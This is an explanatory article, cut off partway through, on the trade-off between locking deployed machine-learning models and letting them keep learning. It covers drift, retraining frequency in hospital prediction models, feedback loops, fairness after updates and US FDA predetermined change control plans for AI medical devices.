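# Restricting what a deployed system learns: the predictability gained and the usefulness lost

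## What can be restricted, what becomes predictable and what is lost

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data and can go on learning after release. This may improve it and help it adapt to a changing world, but it may also stop behaving as it did in testing. Many makers therefore restrict what a released system can learn, or stop it from learning altogether, gaining some predictability but losing some usefulness. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) calls the medical version of this choice the "update problem". Once a regulator has found a system safe and effective, it must decide whether to authorise only the version it examined or also a version that goes on learning.

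An alarm in a children's intensive care unit illustrates the choice. Bedside monitors track heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, and sound an alarm when the readings look dangerous. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* reports that a large share of intensive care alarms call for no treatment, and that staff who hear too many respond slowly or not at all. Developers usually build the alarm from the records of thousands of past patients, but a reading that is normal for one child may be abnormal for another.

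*Patient-specific learning in real time for adaptive monitoring in critical care* (Zhang and Szolovits, 2008) tested an alarm that learned only from the child it was monitoring. The study collected 196 hours of data from 11 patients at Boston Children's Hospital. An observer noted each event and asked the nurse or doctor whether it had deserved an alarm. The program built a model after half an hour and again after one, two, four and eight hours. In the ten longest sessions, the share of moments calling for an alarm that the neural network caught averaged 5% after half an hour of learning, 60% after two hours and 96% after eight. The hospital's standard monitor caught practically all of them from the start. After eight hours, 79% of the network's alarms were correct, against 82% for the standard monitor and 70% for an older type that sounds whenever a single reading crosses a fixed limit.

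An alarm that learns may come to suit the child, but it will miss most emergencies in the first hour, and nobody can test in advance the version that will be running at midnight. The child's condition may also change, so that the morning's data mislead in the evening. An alarm fixed at the factory works from the first minute and applies the same rule to every child, including one whose normal readings are unusual. Zhang and Szolovits expected a mixture to work best, with the general model dominating early in a stay and the personal one later.

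A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps, until the outputs come close to the right answers in a set of examples. Deployment is the release of the trained model into use. In online learning, the weights keep changing while the system is in use, with each new observation or small group of observations. In retraining, developers produce a new version from newer data outside live use and then release it as a replacement. The Boston program fell somewhere between the two because it ran beside live patients but trained each model afresh on everything collected so far. Zhang and Szolovits left true online learning for later work and noted that some delay might even help, since clinicians need time to judge whether an alarm was right.

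### Six restrictions, from strictest to loosest

Applied to the bedside alarm, the main options look like this:

1. No learning. The weights stay as they were at release, and the alarm applies the same rule to its thousandth patient as to its first. This is a locked, or frozen, model.
2. Updates only after approval. Developers may prepare new versions, but a person or a fixed test has to accept each one before it reaches the ward.
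3. Updates at fixed intervals. A new version goes out every month or every year, trained on whatever data have come in.
4. A low learning rate. The weights change during use, but each observation moves them only slightly, so one strange night cannot undo what months of data have established.
5. Learning in some parts only. Most of the model stays frozen, and perhaps only the final alarm threshold adjusts to the child.
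6. Free learning within output limits. The model may change in any way, but a fixed rule outside it constrains the result: the alarm always sounds when oxygen falls below a set level, whatever the model has learned.

The order is rough, since a yearly retraining that nobody checks can change a system more in one day than slow online learning does in a year. Designers also often combine several restrictions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a common example. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes their usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer may collect feedback and release a new version later, but the weights do not change while people use the model.

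An approval rule can use fixed thresholds. *AEGIS* demonstrates one on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers test each new version on the same 4,067 patient records, which they keep out of training. The rule rejects a version that detects fewer than 65% of sepsis cases. Clinicians review a version that detects fewer than 66% of cases or correctly identifies fewer than 60% of the patients without sepsis.

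Low learning rates and partial freezing respond to a difficulty inside neural networks. A basic training step changes the weights *w* by the rule

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*

where *L* measures the error on the current examples, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and *η*, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Older examples do not appear in the formula. Since a network uses the same weights for many purposes, a step that reduces the error on new data may increase it on old data. The result can be catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or habits when a network trains on something new, which *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) traces back to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Tasks with entirely separate weights would not interfere with one another, but they could not share anything either.

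Protecting a system against forgetting tends to reduce its plasticity, which is how readily it changes in response to new data. Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, warn against equating stability with a ban on change. They judge an update by whether it harms abilities that still apply or may be needed again, not by how many weights it overwrites. They also describe two effects that complicate testing a learning system. Performance on old tasks may drop sharply at the start of new training and then partly recover, so a test at the end of training can miss the drop. A long series of updates can also gradually leave a network unable to learn much.

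In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) measured how much performance is lost when part of a network is frozen. They trained a network to detect disease in X-ray images, then retrained it four times as the mix of patients and imaging equipment gradually changed. When the whole network could learn, its performance stayed fairly steady on both current and earlier data. When only the last layer could learn, the network still did about as well on the earlier data, but its performance on current data fell over the four updates. This was a simulation, and gradual change is the easy case for a network that can learn freely. Results were more erratic in another of their experiments, where the change was more rapid.

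Output limits restrict what a system can do, but not what it learns. If software is allowed to draft prescriptions, a badly drafted one is still within the limits. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes confining software that prepares orders and sorts messages for kidney specialists to authorised actions, but it still warns that unrestricted learning during routine care may carry unacceptable risks.

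### Four senses of "predictable"

Calling a system predictable may mean that the same input gives the same output, that the system in use is the one that was tested, that users can foresee what it will do, or that its performance stays within known bounds. A restriction that ensures one of these can do little for another.

The most direct aim of locking is repeatable output. The US definition of a locked algorithm, which Burgon and colleagues quote, requires the same result each time for the same input. Fixed weights do not always achieve this. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test that gave a frozen language model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at a setting that always selects the most likely next word. The model produced 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces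 of words), after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. Code that fixed the order of addition made all 1,000 answers identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of that code took 42 seconds for a job that otherwise took 26.

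Small differences of this kind do not stop a test from applying to the system in use. If the weights are frozen, evaluators test the same model that people use, and the results hold until the next release. A system that learns in use soon has different weights from the ones the evaluators tested. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that such systems also come to differ from place to place. Two hospitals may install identical copies, but each copy then learns from its own hospital's patients, equipment and staff habits until the same input produces different outputs. A regulator would then have to monitor every copy, which would be expensive.

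Doctors and drivers rely on their own experience to judge when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If she keeps trusting the model on those patients, she may make worse decisions than she did before the update.

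In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, online workers judged 150 objects with help from an automated adviser that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned four cents and accepting wrong advice cost sixteen, so workers could profit only by learning where the adviser failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through, the researchers switched to an adviser that was right 85% of the time. Workers did worse than they would have with the old adviser if the new one failed in new places, and better if it only removed old errors. Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee that an update will only remove old errors. When the researchers retrained a simple model of hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, it improved overall but was right in only 40% of the cases that the old model had got right.

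Locking therefore helps users indirectly, by giving them time to learn where a system fails, but it cannot make the failures easy to learn. In the same research, people had more trouble with errors that followed a complicated pattern or occurred partly at random, and a frozen model can have such errors.

The remaining sense of predictability concerns aggregate results. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. They do not need to foresee each output. A hospital may know that its alarm misses two emergencies in a hundred without knowing which two. This kind of predictability probably matters most to patients, but locking the model does not guarantee it, because performance also depends on the conditions in which the model is used.

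### Drift

Drift is change over time in the data a system meets, or in the relation between its inputs and the right outputs. *Drift Happens* (2026) separates three forms, with *X* for the inputs and *Y* for the right answer:

- In covariate shift the inputs *P*(*X*) change but their meaning *P*(*Y*|*X*) does not, as when a ward begins to admit older patients.
- In label shift the frequency of the answers *P*(*Y*) changes, as when an illness becomes rarer.
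- In concept drift *P*(*Y*|*X*) itself changes, so that the same readings call for a different answer than before.

The pace of change also varies. *CaDrift* (2026) lists abrupt change, a gradual transition in which old and new conditions coexist, small changes at every step, and the return of old conditions. The last is a problem for a system that has learned the new conditions by forgetting the old ones.

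Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed a fixed model through several years of drift. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the model, whose coefficients are based on 2016 records, to score more than five million patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In 2016, 18.3% of the patients in the top tenth of risk went on to be admitted or die, compared with 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The decline produced about 18,288 extra false positives over the whole period. The researchers found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, so the model's performance had been stable until the pandemic.

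Much of that decline looks like label shift. The share of all veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the model kept flagging a tenth of them. It caught about 48% of the cases at both the start and end of the period, so the drop in cases alone would reduce the share of correct flags to roughly 14%. A retrained model that flagged the same tenth would have had much the same problem unless it ranked patients better, so learning can recover only part of the performance lost to drift.

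Abrupt drift leaves less time to react. The University of Michigan paused the alerts from a widely used sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives two possible explanations. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been accurate but too many for the available staff to handle.

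Tests before release are poorly suited to catching any of this. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that retrospective tests and static benchmarks, the main evidence for many AI devices, "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* observes that a locked system is no safer in itself, since it may keep applying outdated data to current patients.

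Unrestricted learning does not keep performance within bounds either. According to Hatherley and Sparrow, a medical system could get worse by learning if it picks up a false association from new patients, suddenly loses what it had learned, or takes in data that an attacker has planted. An attack on a locked system can spoil individual outputs, but an attack on one that learns could affect every later patient.

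### The kinds of loss

Stale knowledge is the loss most closely tied to drift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model built on intensive care admissions from 2008 to 2010. Per 100 admissions in 2017 to 2019, the model would miss one more case among the 11 patients with sepsis than it did in 2008 to 2010, and raise seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. That is a moderate decline over about nine years. Knowledge of software goes out of date faster. A coding assistant that finished training in January has no information about a programming library released in March.

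Even an up-to-date model can fit a particular hospital or person badly. A study from the same laboratory as the Boston alarm found that some models built on one group of patients did significantly worse on two others. Adjusting only the models' thresholds, with data from 9% of the new patients, greatly improved them, so a designer may be able to recover much of the local fit without letting the whole model change. Hospitals could instead train a common model together and keep all copies identical. Hatherley and Sparrow object that a common model may suit the largest group of patients but serve smaller groups badly, and these groups are often already under-represented in the data.

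Some errors persist even after a user has pointed them out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that repeats a mistake in a team's code after the hundredth correction. The system has received the information it lacked, but the restriction prevents that information from having any lasting effect. Some caution is reasonable because corrections can themselves be wrong. Five times in the Boston study, the researchers revised the clinicians' verdict on an event after seeing how the child fared over the next half hour. But five revisions in 196 hours would justify a short delay before the system learns from corrections, and hardly a ban on learning from them.

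A repair can also be delayed after the developer has it ready. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that regulators in China and Japan tend to approve locked versions, so a manufacturer with a significant improvement faces a lengthy new application while the old version stays in use. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* describes a similar situation in the European Union, where any significant change to an algorithm requires a new assessment and the rules do not explicitly cover devices that learn after release. Some manufacturers may respond by freezing their models.

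## What hospital prediction models lose when they are retrained less often

What a hospital loses by delaying an update depends on how quickly the old version goes out of date. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, measured this at Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia. Their model estimates the probability that the hospital will admit a child, using what a triage nurse records when the child arrives in the emergency department. The sum of a day's probabilities forecasts how many beds the new arrivals will need.

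The researchers had records of 409,307 visits from July 2018 to June 2024, about a fifth of which ended in admission. They trained the model on the first year and ran it through the next five in order, so every version made predictions only about later visits. They did this ten times, once without retraining the model and nine times retraining it at a fixed interval, from weekly to every three years.

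### Ranking patients and counting beds

One of the study's two main measures was discrimination, a model's ability to tell patients apart. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen child who went on to a ward had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who went home. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

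The daily bed error depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. If three children have predicted admission probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the forecast is the sum, 1.2 beds. If the hospital admits two of them, the error is 0.8 beds. If forecasts are too low by 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 beds on three days and too high by 3.0 on a fourth, the mean absolute error is 3.0 beds.

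A model can rank patients correctly and still forecast the wrong number of beds. Suppose the hospital starts admitting more children of every kind, and the true probabilities for those three patients rise to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The model still ranks them correctly, but its forecast is now 0.3 beds too low, an average of 0.1 beds per child. About 187 children a day came to the Perth emergency department, so the same average error would leave the forecast almost 19 beds short.

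| Retraining interval | Mean AUROC | Mean daily bed error | Median daily bed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| Two weeks | 0.843 | 2.61 | 2.17 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| Two months | 0.841 | 2.88 | 2.15 |
| Three months | 0.842 | 3.69 | 2.48 |
| Six months | 0.840 | 3.53 | 2.55 |
| One year | 0.837 | 4.08 | 2.96 |
| Two years | 0.831 | 3.94 | 2.82 |
| Three years | 0.843 | 5.86 | 4.50 |
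| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 | 8.06 |

The hospital admitted about 38 children a day, so the mean error was about 7% of demand with weekly retraining and 20% without retraining. The static model's bed error rose from 2.73 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, when the weekly model's was 1.8. Over the same period, the static model's AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. Retraining every three years gave the same AUROC as retraining every week, but more than twice the bed error. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have seen little reason to retrain.

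The static model's predictions worsened mostly after the start of 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia and the model began to predict too few admissions. The share of visits that ended in admission rose only from 19.7% in 2019 to 20.9% in early 2024, which would explain an error of only about two beds a day. Williams and colleagues found larger effects from concept drift, meaning changes in how admission related to triage priority, the presenting complaint and other inputs. The model still ranked visits by likelihood of admission fairly well, so a hospital could perhaps recover much of the loss by recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities but keeps the ranking. The study did not compare recalibration with full retraining.

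The bed error with monthly retraining was not significantly different from the error with weekly retraining, but every interval of two months or more gave a significantly larger error. The researchers call the monthly schedule "non-inferior", although they tested only for a difference and did not set in advance how large a loss they would accept. The median errors were 2.14 and 2.15 beds, so the distinction makes little practical difference here.

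Retraining less often did not always increase the error. The mean error was higher with retraining every three months than every six, probably because of a few very bad weeks, since the three-month schedule had a slightly better median. Retraining every two years gave a lower mean and median error than retraining yearly. With so few retrainings in five years, a schedule's results may depend heavily on whether a retraining happens to fall soon after a large change.

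Some of the error had little to do with the retraining schedule. The weekly model had its worst quarter in mid-2021, when the number of visits varied most from day to day, and across the study its error rose and fell with that variation.

A full retraining took about five minutes on four high-end processors, so computing time was little reason to wait. A hospital has better reasons if a regulator must approve changes to the software or if staff need time to check each new version, but the simulation included neither delay. The results give average performance under each schedule but not how often a new version did worse than the one it replaced, so they show the performance lost by waiting but not the risk of a harmful update.

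### Models that gained little from more retraining

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, ran a similar test at another Perth hospital, which treats mostly adults. They trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. The average bed error was 7.42 without retraining, 4.02 with half-yearly retraining and 4.48 with quarterly retraining. The quarterly and half-yearly schedules did not differ significantly. (These figures are not comparable with the children's hospital's. The error on the training data was only 0.035 beds, which suggests that days with too high a forecast cancelled out days with too low a one.)

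This was a fairly weak test of retraining frequency, because for half of the quarters the models under the two schedules had trained on the same data. Each retraining also used every visit since 2016. By the end of 2021 a new quarter supplied less than 5% of the training data, so a recent change in admissions could influence the model only slightly. Bed error rose over the six years under both schedules. The children's hospital simulation used a rolling window of data instead. How much old data to keep may matter as much as how often to retrain.

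Retraining or updating models that predict antibiotic resistance in Oxford made almost no difference to their performance. When a patient has a bloodstream infection, doctors must choose an antibiotic a day or more before the laboratory can report which drugs will work. Yuan, Luk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, trained models on infections from 2017 to 2021 to predict resistance to seven antibiotics. They then compared three versions on infections from 2023: the original, one retrained from scratch with the 2022 data included, and one updated with the 2022 data alone.

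Resistance rates had stayed fairly stable, so the new versions had little drift to correct. The inputs also kept the original model partly up to date. For nearly every antibiotic, the most important input was the time since the patient's last resistant sample, and other inputs gave recent resistance rates in the population. A frozen model can respond to new conditions in this way as long as its inputs describe those conditions and keep the same meaning.

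The Oxford result has limits too. The test covered only two years beyond the training data, with roughly 700 infections a year, and it compared models by AUROC, which did not show most of the drift in Perth. The result is still a reason to doubt that one schedule suits all models. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* reports proposals to retrain or recalibrate such models every year, but doing so would have helped very little in Oxford in 2023.

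How a hospital records the outcome may help explain why some models become outdated faster. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes calibration shifts in models of delirium and sepsis, and suggests that these shifts may occur because the outcomes are defined by diagnosis codes, which change with coding policy. Definitions based on laboratory values, such as that of acute kidney injury, are probably more stable. On this view, antibiotic resistance is a relatively stable target because a laboratory measures it, whereas admission is a decision that can change with hospital policy and bed supply.

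### Updates that help patients unequally

The Perth children's hospital study left out race and income, so it could not show whether retraining helped some groups of children more than others. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for such differences in 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals over 11 years. They used data from 2013 to build models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They tracked a frozen copy of each model and a second copy that they recalibrated whenever a detector found its calibration had worsened. They recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

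Updating affected fairness differently in each model. The gap in accuracy between men and women widened in all three frozen models. Updating returned the gap to about its original size in the readmission model, limited its growth in the mortality model and had no clear effect on it in the pneumonia model. The frozen pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap between them.

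In one case the frozen model looked fairer because its pneumonia predictions became less well calibrated for men while staying about the same for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration left a larger gap than freezing did and helped men more, probably because the update was fitted to all patients and men made up about 91% of the cases. It would be odd to prefer the frozen model for a smaller gap that came from getting worse for men, so a hospital needs to see each group's results as well as the difference between them.

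Updating also had a drawback unrelated to fairness. It restored the readmission model's overall accuracy and calibration, but the updated model identified a smaller share of actual readmissions than the model had at the start. The frozen version identified more of them over time.

Chance differences in a sample can make it hard to check whether an update has narrowed a gap between groups. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give an example in which a frozen model detects 50% of cases in both groups, while its replacement detects 50% in one and 55% in the other, so the update has widened the gap by five percentage points. In a sample, the frozen model's two rates will differ a little by chance, and an audit that measures only the size of the difference, ignoring its direction, will record a gap where there is none. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from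 the other, such audits would report an average widening of only about three points. Averaging ten of them would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

An update that adds a new kind of input can do more serious harm. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, added laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission three hours after a patient reaches the emergency department. Some patients have no results by then. Each model flagged the 20% of patients with the highest scores. Among patients without results who were later admitted, the new model flagged 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for a model retrained on the old inputs. The new model flagged more of the admitted patients overall and was better calibrated by their measures, so it would have looked better on standard checks. A second hospital showed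 almost the same pattern. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results undid most or all of the loss, with almost no downside.

### Models that change their own training data

A hospital uses a prediction model in the hope that staff will act on it. If they do, the records used to train the next version will partly reflect the model's influence. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can mislead a retrained model.

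Retraining can reinforce a self-fulfilling prediction. In one hypothetical example, a hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so doctors withhold the treatment and the patient dies. After enough such cases, developers retrain the model and its estimate for these patients falls to zero. Treatment might have improved enough since then to save similar patients, but the records cannot show this because none of them received the artificial lung.

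A problem can also arise when the model works well. For example, an alarm warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall, staff give fluids and drugs, and the pressure holds. The record shows danger signs followed by a good outcome. A new version trained on many such records may treat the danger signs as harmless. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that the new version could underestimate the risk for later patients who do not receive the treatment.

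Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this effect with intensive care records. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period and imagined using it in the next. For a small share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if the warning had saved them. They also assumed that staff would neglect a few patients with low scores, so they changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whose survival the model correctly predicted. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

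One retraining made the model considerably worse even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. The AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the warnings had no effect on the records. Specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, which means the model would falsely flag 73% of survivors instead of 56%. The assumption about neglect may explain part of this. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two retrainings. Across the conditions in the published version, one retraining reduced specificity by between 9% and 39%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

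Vaid and colleagues tried recording which patients staff had treated because of a warning, and also tried leaving those patients out of the training data. Neither method fully restored specificity. Even if developers freeze the first model, its warnings still alter the records they use to build other models. In a second simulation, hospitals used a model that predicted kidney injury. A new model that predicted deaths, some of which followed from kidney injury, then lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

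These results matter more for models that prompt treatment, such as the blood-pressure alarm in Balcarcel and colleagues' example, than for the Perth models, which forecast total demand for beds and are not meant to guide individual patients' treatment. A successful alarm can look inaccurate because each emergency that staff prevent appears in the records as a false alarm. Retraining on those records may make a good alarm worse. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomised trials to measure how a model affects care, and models that estimate a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. Both require more data and effort than ordinary retraining.

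### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, used 3,933 simulated runs to compare retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining only when performance drops. The data came from an artificial task, records of computer network attacks and records of loans. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings and included a delay between the decision to retrain and the release of the new version. The performance-based systems used either an alarm that responds when recent errors exceed a threshold or a statistical detector that responds when the error rate has clearly changed.

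When models stayed frozen between retrainings, the fixed schedule did best under abrupt and gradual drift. On the artificial task, its accuracy averaged 70% after an abrupt change, against 62% for the error threshold and 61% for the detector. After a gradual change, the figures were 71%, 61% and 55%. Alarms did better only when the data switched back and forth between two conditions. An alarm tends to respond soon after each switch, while a fixed schedule matches the switches only by luck. The threshold reached 60% and the detector 58%, against 56% for the schedule, but this advantage was too small to be statistically reliable.

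The alarms failed for different reasons. Random variation often triggered the error threshold, which used up most of its retrainings before the real change came. With short delays, it retrained about 12 times before the change and never after it. A longer delay improved its results under abrupt drift because no new retraining could start while another was in progress, which left some for later. The statistical detector was not sensitive enough and often missed a slow rise in errors.

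Both problems are worse when only a few retrainings are possible. If a new version takes five minutes of computing, as in Perth, a few false alarms do little harm. If each new version needs clinical review or approval, a limit of five or ten retrainings may be realistic. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by retraining at least monthly and also whenever the bed error crosses a set threshold.

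Dasari also tested online learning, and adding full retraining to it made almost no practical difference. On the artificial task, the online learner reached 77% accuracy after the change without any full retraining, while frozen models averaged 66% with scheduled retraining and 51% with none. For network attacks, the online learner reached 96%, compared with 84% for scheduled retraining. On the loan data its advantage was only about one percentage point, so the accuracy lost by freezing varied widely even within one study.

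The online learner received the right answer immediately after each prediction, an advantage hospitals could rarely give it. When a model predicts deaths within 30 days of surgery, a patient's survival can't be confirmed for a month, and by then staff may have changed the outcome by acting on the model's warning. Dasari also used a simple linear model, which is quick to update, and a large neural network might behave differently.

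The time needed to train and release a new version also limits how often a model can be retrained on a schedule. In Dasari's simulations, a new version was due every 500 observations, but training and release took 520, so every second retraining was lost. A hospital that planned to retrain monthly but needed five weeks to train, check and release each version would in effect retrain every two months.

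## Medical devices: locked models and changes approved in advance

Many countries regulate diagnostic software as a medical device and require authorisation before sale. A company that sells such software is therefore usually not free to retrain it every month, as a hospital may be with a model it built to forecast bed demand. Authorisation is based on tests of one version, and *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from that version.

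Regulators have mostly dealt with this by authorising locked versions. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and *AEGIS* reports that the devices on the market are generally still locked.

### The update problem

Device law developed around products that stay the same. A hip implant sold next year will have the same design as the one the regulator examined, unless the manufacturer changes it. Babic and colleagues, who posed the update problem in 2019, point out that drugs and ordinary devices seldom raise it, and that much of the potential benefit of medical AI comes from its ability to keep evolving.

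In the United States, a manufacturer generally had to file a new submission with the FDA before making any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining could count as one. In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) describe reapproval as slow and very expensive, particularly for small companies.

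In 2019, FDA proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in their original application, so that a single review could cover them. Babic and colleagues responded the same year that regulators should focus on continuous monitoring and rely less on advance plans. They thought the important questions were whether a system stays reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly.

A manufacturer can list the changes it intends to make, but it cannot foresee every change in patients, equipment or medical practice that might call for an update. Monitoring can detect problems that nobody foresaw, but it finds a harmful update only after the update has reached patients. It also cannot rely on FDA's database of adverse events to reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. *AEGIS* says the database cannot capture such a decline because nobody has to report it.

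Advance plans became part of US law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. FDA published its final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

### The three parts of a US change control plan

A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and FDA reviews both. The authorisation then covers any later change described in the plan, provided the manufacturer makes it as the plan specifies. If FDA finds problems with the plan that the manufacturer cannot resolve, FDA may authorise the device without the plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that a plan should contain, and the current edition (2025) lists the same three.

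The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA wants a short list of specific changes the manufacturer can test. A plan may cover retraining on new data of the same kind, adding an input such as the patient's age, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for a group within the approved population. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software will apply each update, and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

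A plan can therefore keep a device nearly locked, with an update once a year or less, or let it adapt continuously. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates may go. US rules do not forbid a device from learning while in use, but the manufacturer would have to convince FDA in advance that the limits were safe.

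The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four matters:

- Data. The manufacturer describes how it will collect new records, replace old ones and keep the test cases separate from the training data.
- Retraining. The protocol names the parts of the software that may change and the triggers for retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a sign of drift.
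- Evaluation. The manufacturer fixes the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps to prevent a gradual decline through repeated approvals.
- Release. The protocol describes how the update will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

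If a new version fails its evaluation because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. FDA also asks whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version, but only "if applicable".

The protocol leaves much to the manufacturer's discretion. González and colleagues point out that neither the US guidance nor the European Union's AI Act defines better or worse performance. They want manufacturers to decide before approval how to weigh measures that move in opposite directions, and what to do when a new version helps some patients and harms others. The mixed results of updating models for US veterans suggest that this will often happen. Hatherley and Sparrow shared critics' concerns that the FDA's 2019 proposal gave little detail about monitoring and suggested that manufacturers might do it themselves. The final guidance gives more detail,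 but the manufacturer still does most of the monitoring.

The impact assessment sets out the plan's benefits and risks. It compares the unmodified device with versions that each include only one of the changes, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. A new input and a retrained model might each be harmless alone but cause problems together.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer plans to retrain an intensive care alarm to reduce false alarms. A new version passes if false alarms fall significantly while sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original's. In a second scenario, the manufacturer discovers that the retrained alarm can also predict emergencies. The manufacturer cannot add this claim to the device without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.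 Patients may miss some benefit during the delay, but nobody has yet tested the predictions by an agreed method.

Other changes outside a plan need a new submission for the same reason. A manufacturer of software that analyses skin lesions would need one before using a heat-sensing camera that the plan did not mention, or before giving results directly to patients. The manufacturer must also carry out each change as the plan describes. In an example about ventilator settings, the plan allowed the retraining, but the change no longer qualified because the manufacturer had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised. Revising the plan also generally requires a new submission, and no plan can change what the device is intended to do. A manufacturer that releases a significant change outside its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the product.

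### One update from start to finish: Fibresolve version 2

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases to choose the right treatment, and they sometimes need a surgical biopsy to be sure. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024 together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for IMVARIA, compare version 2 with version 1 in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*.

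The company made a single planned change. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1's neural network with a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

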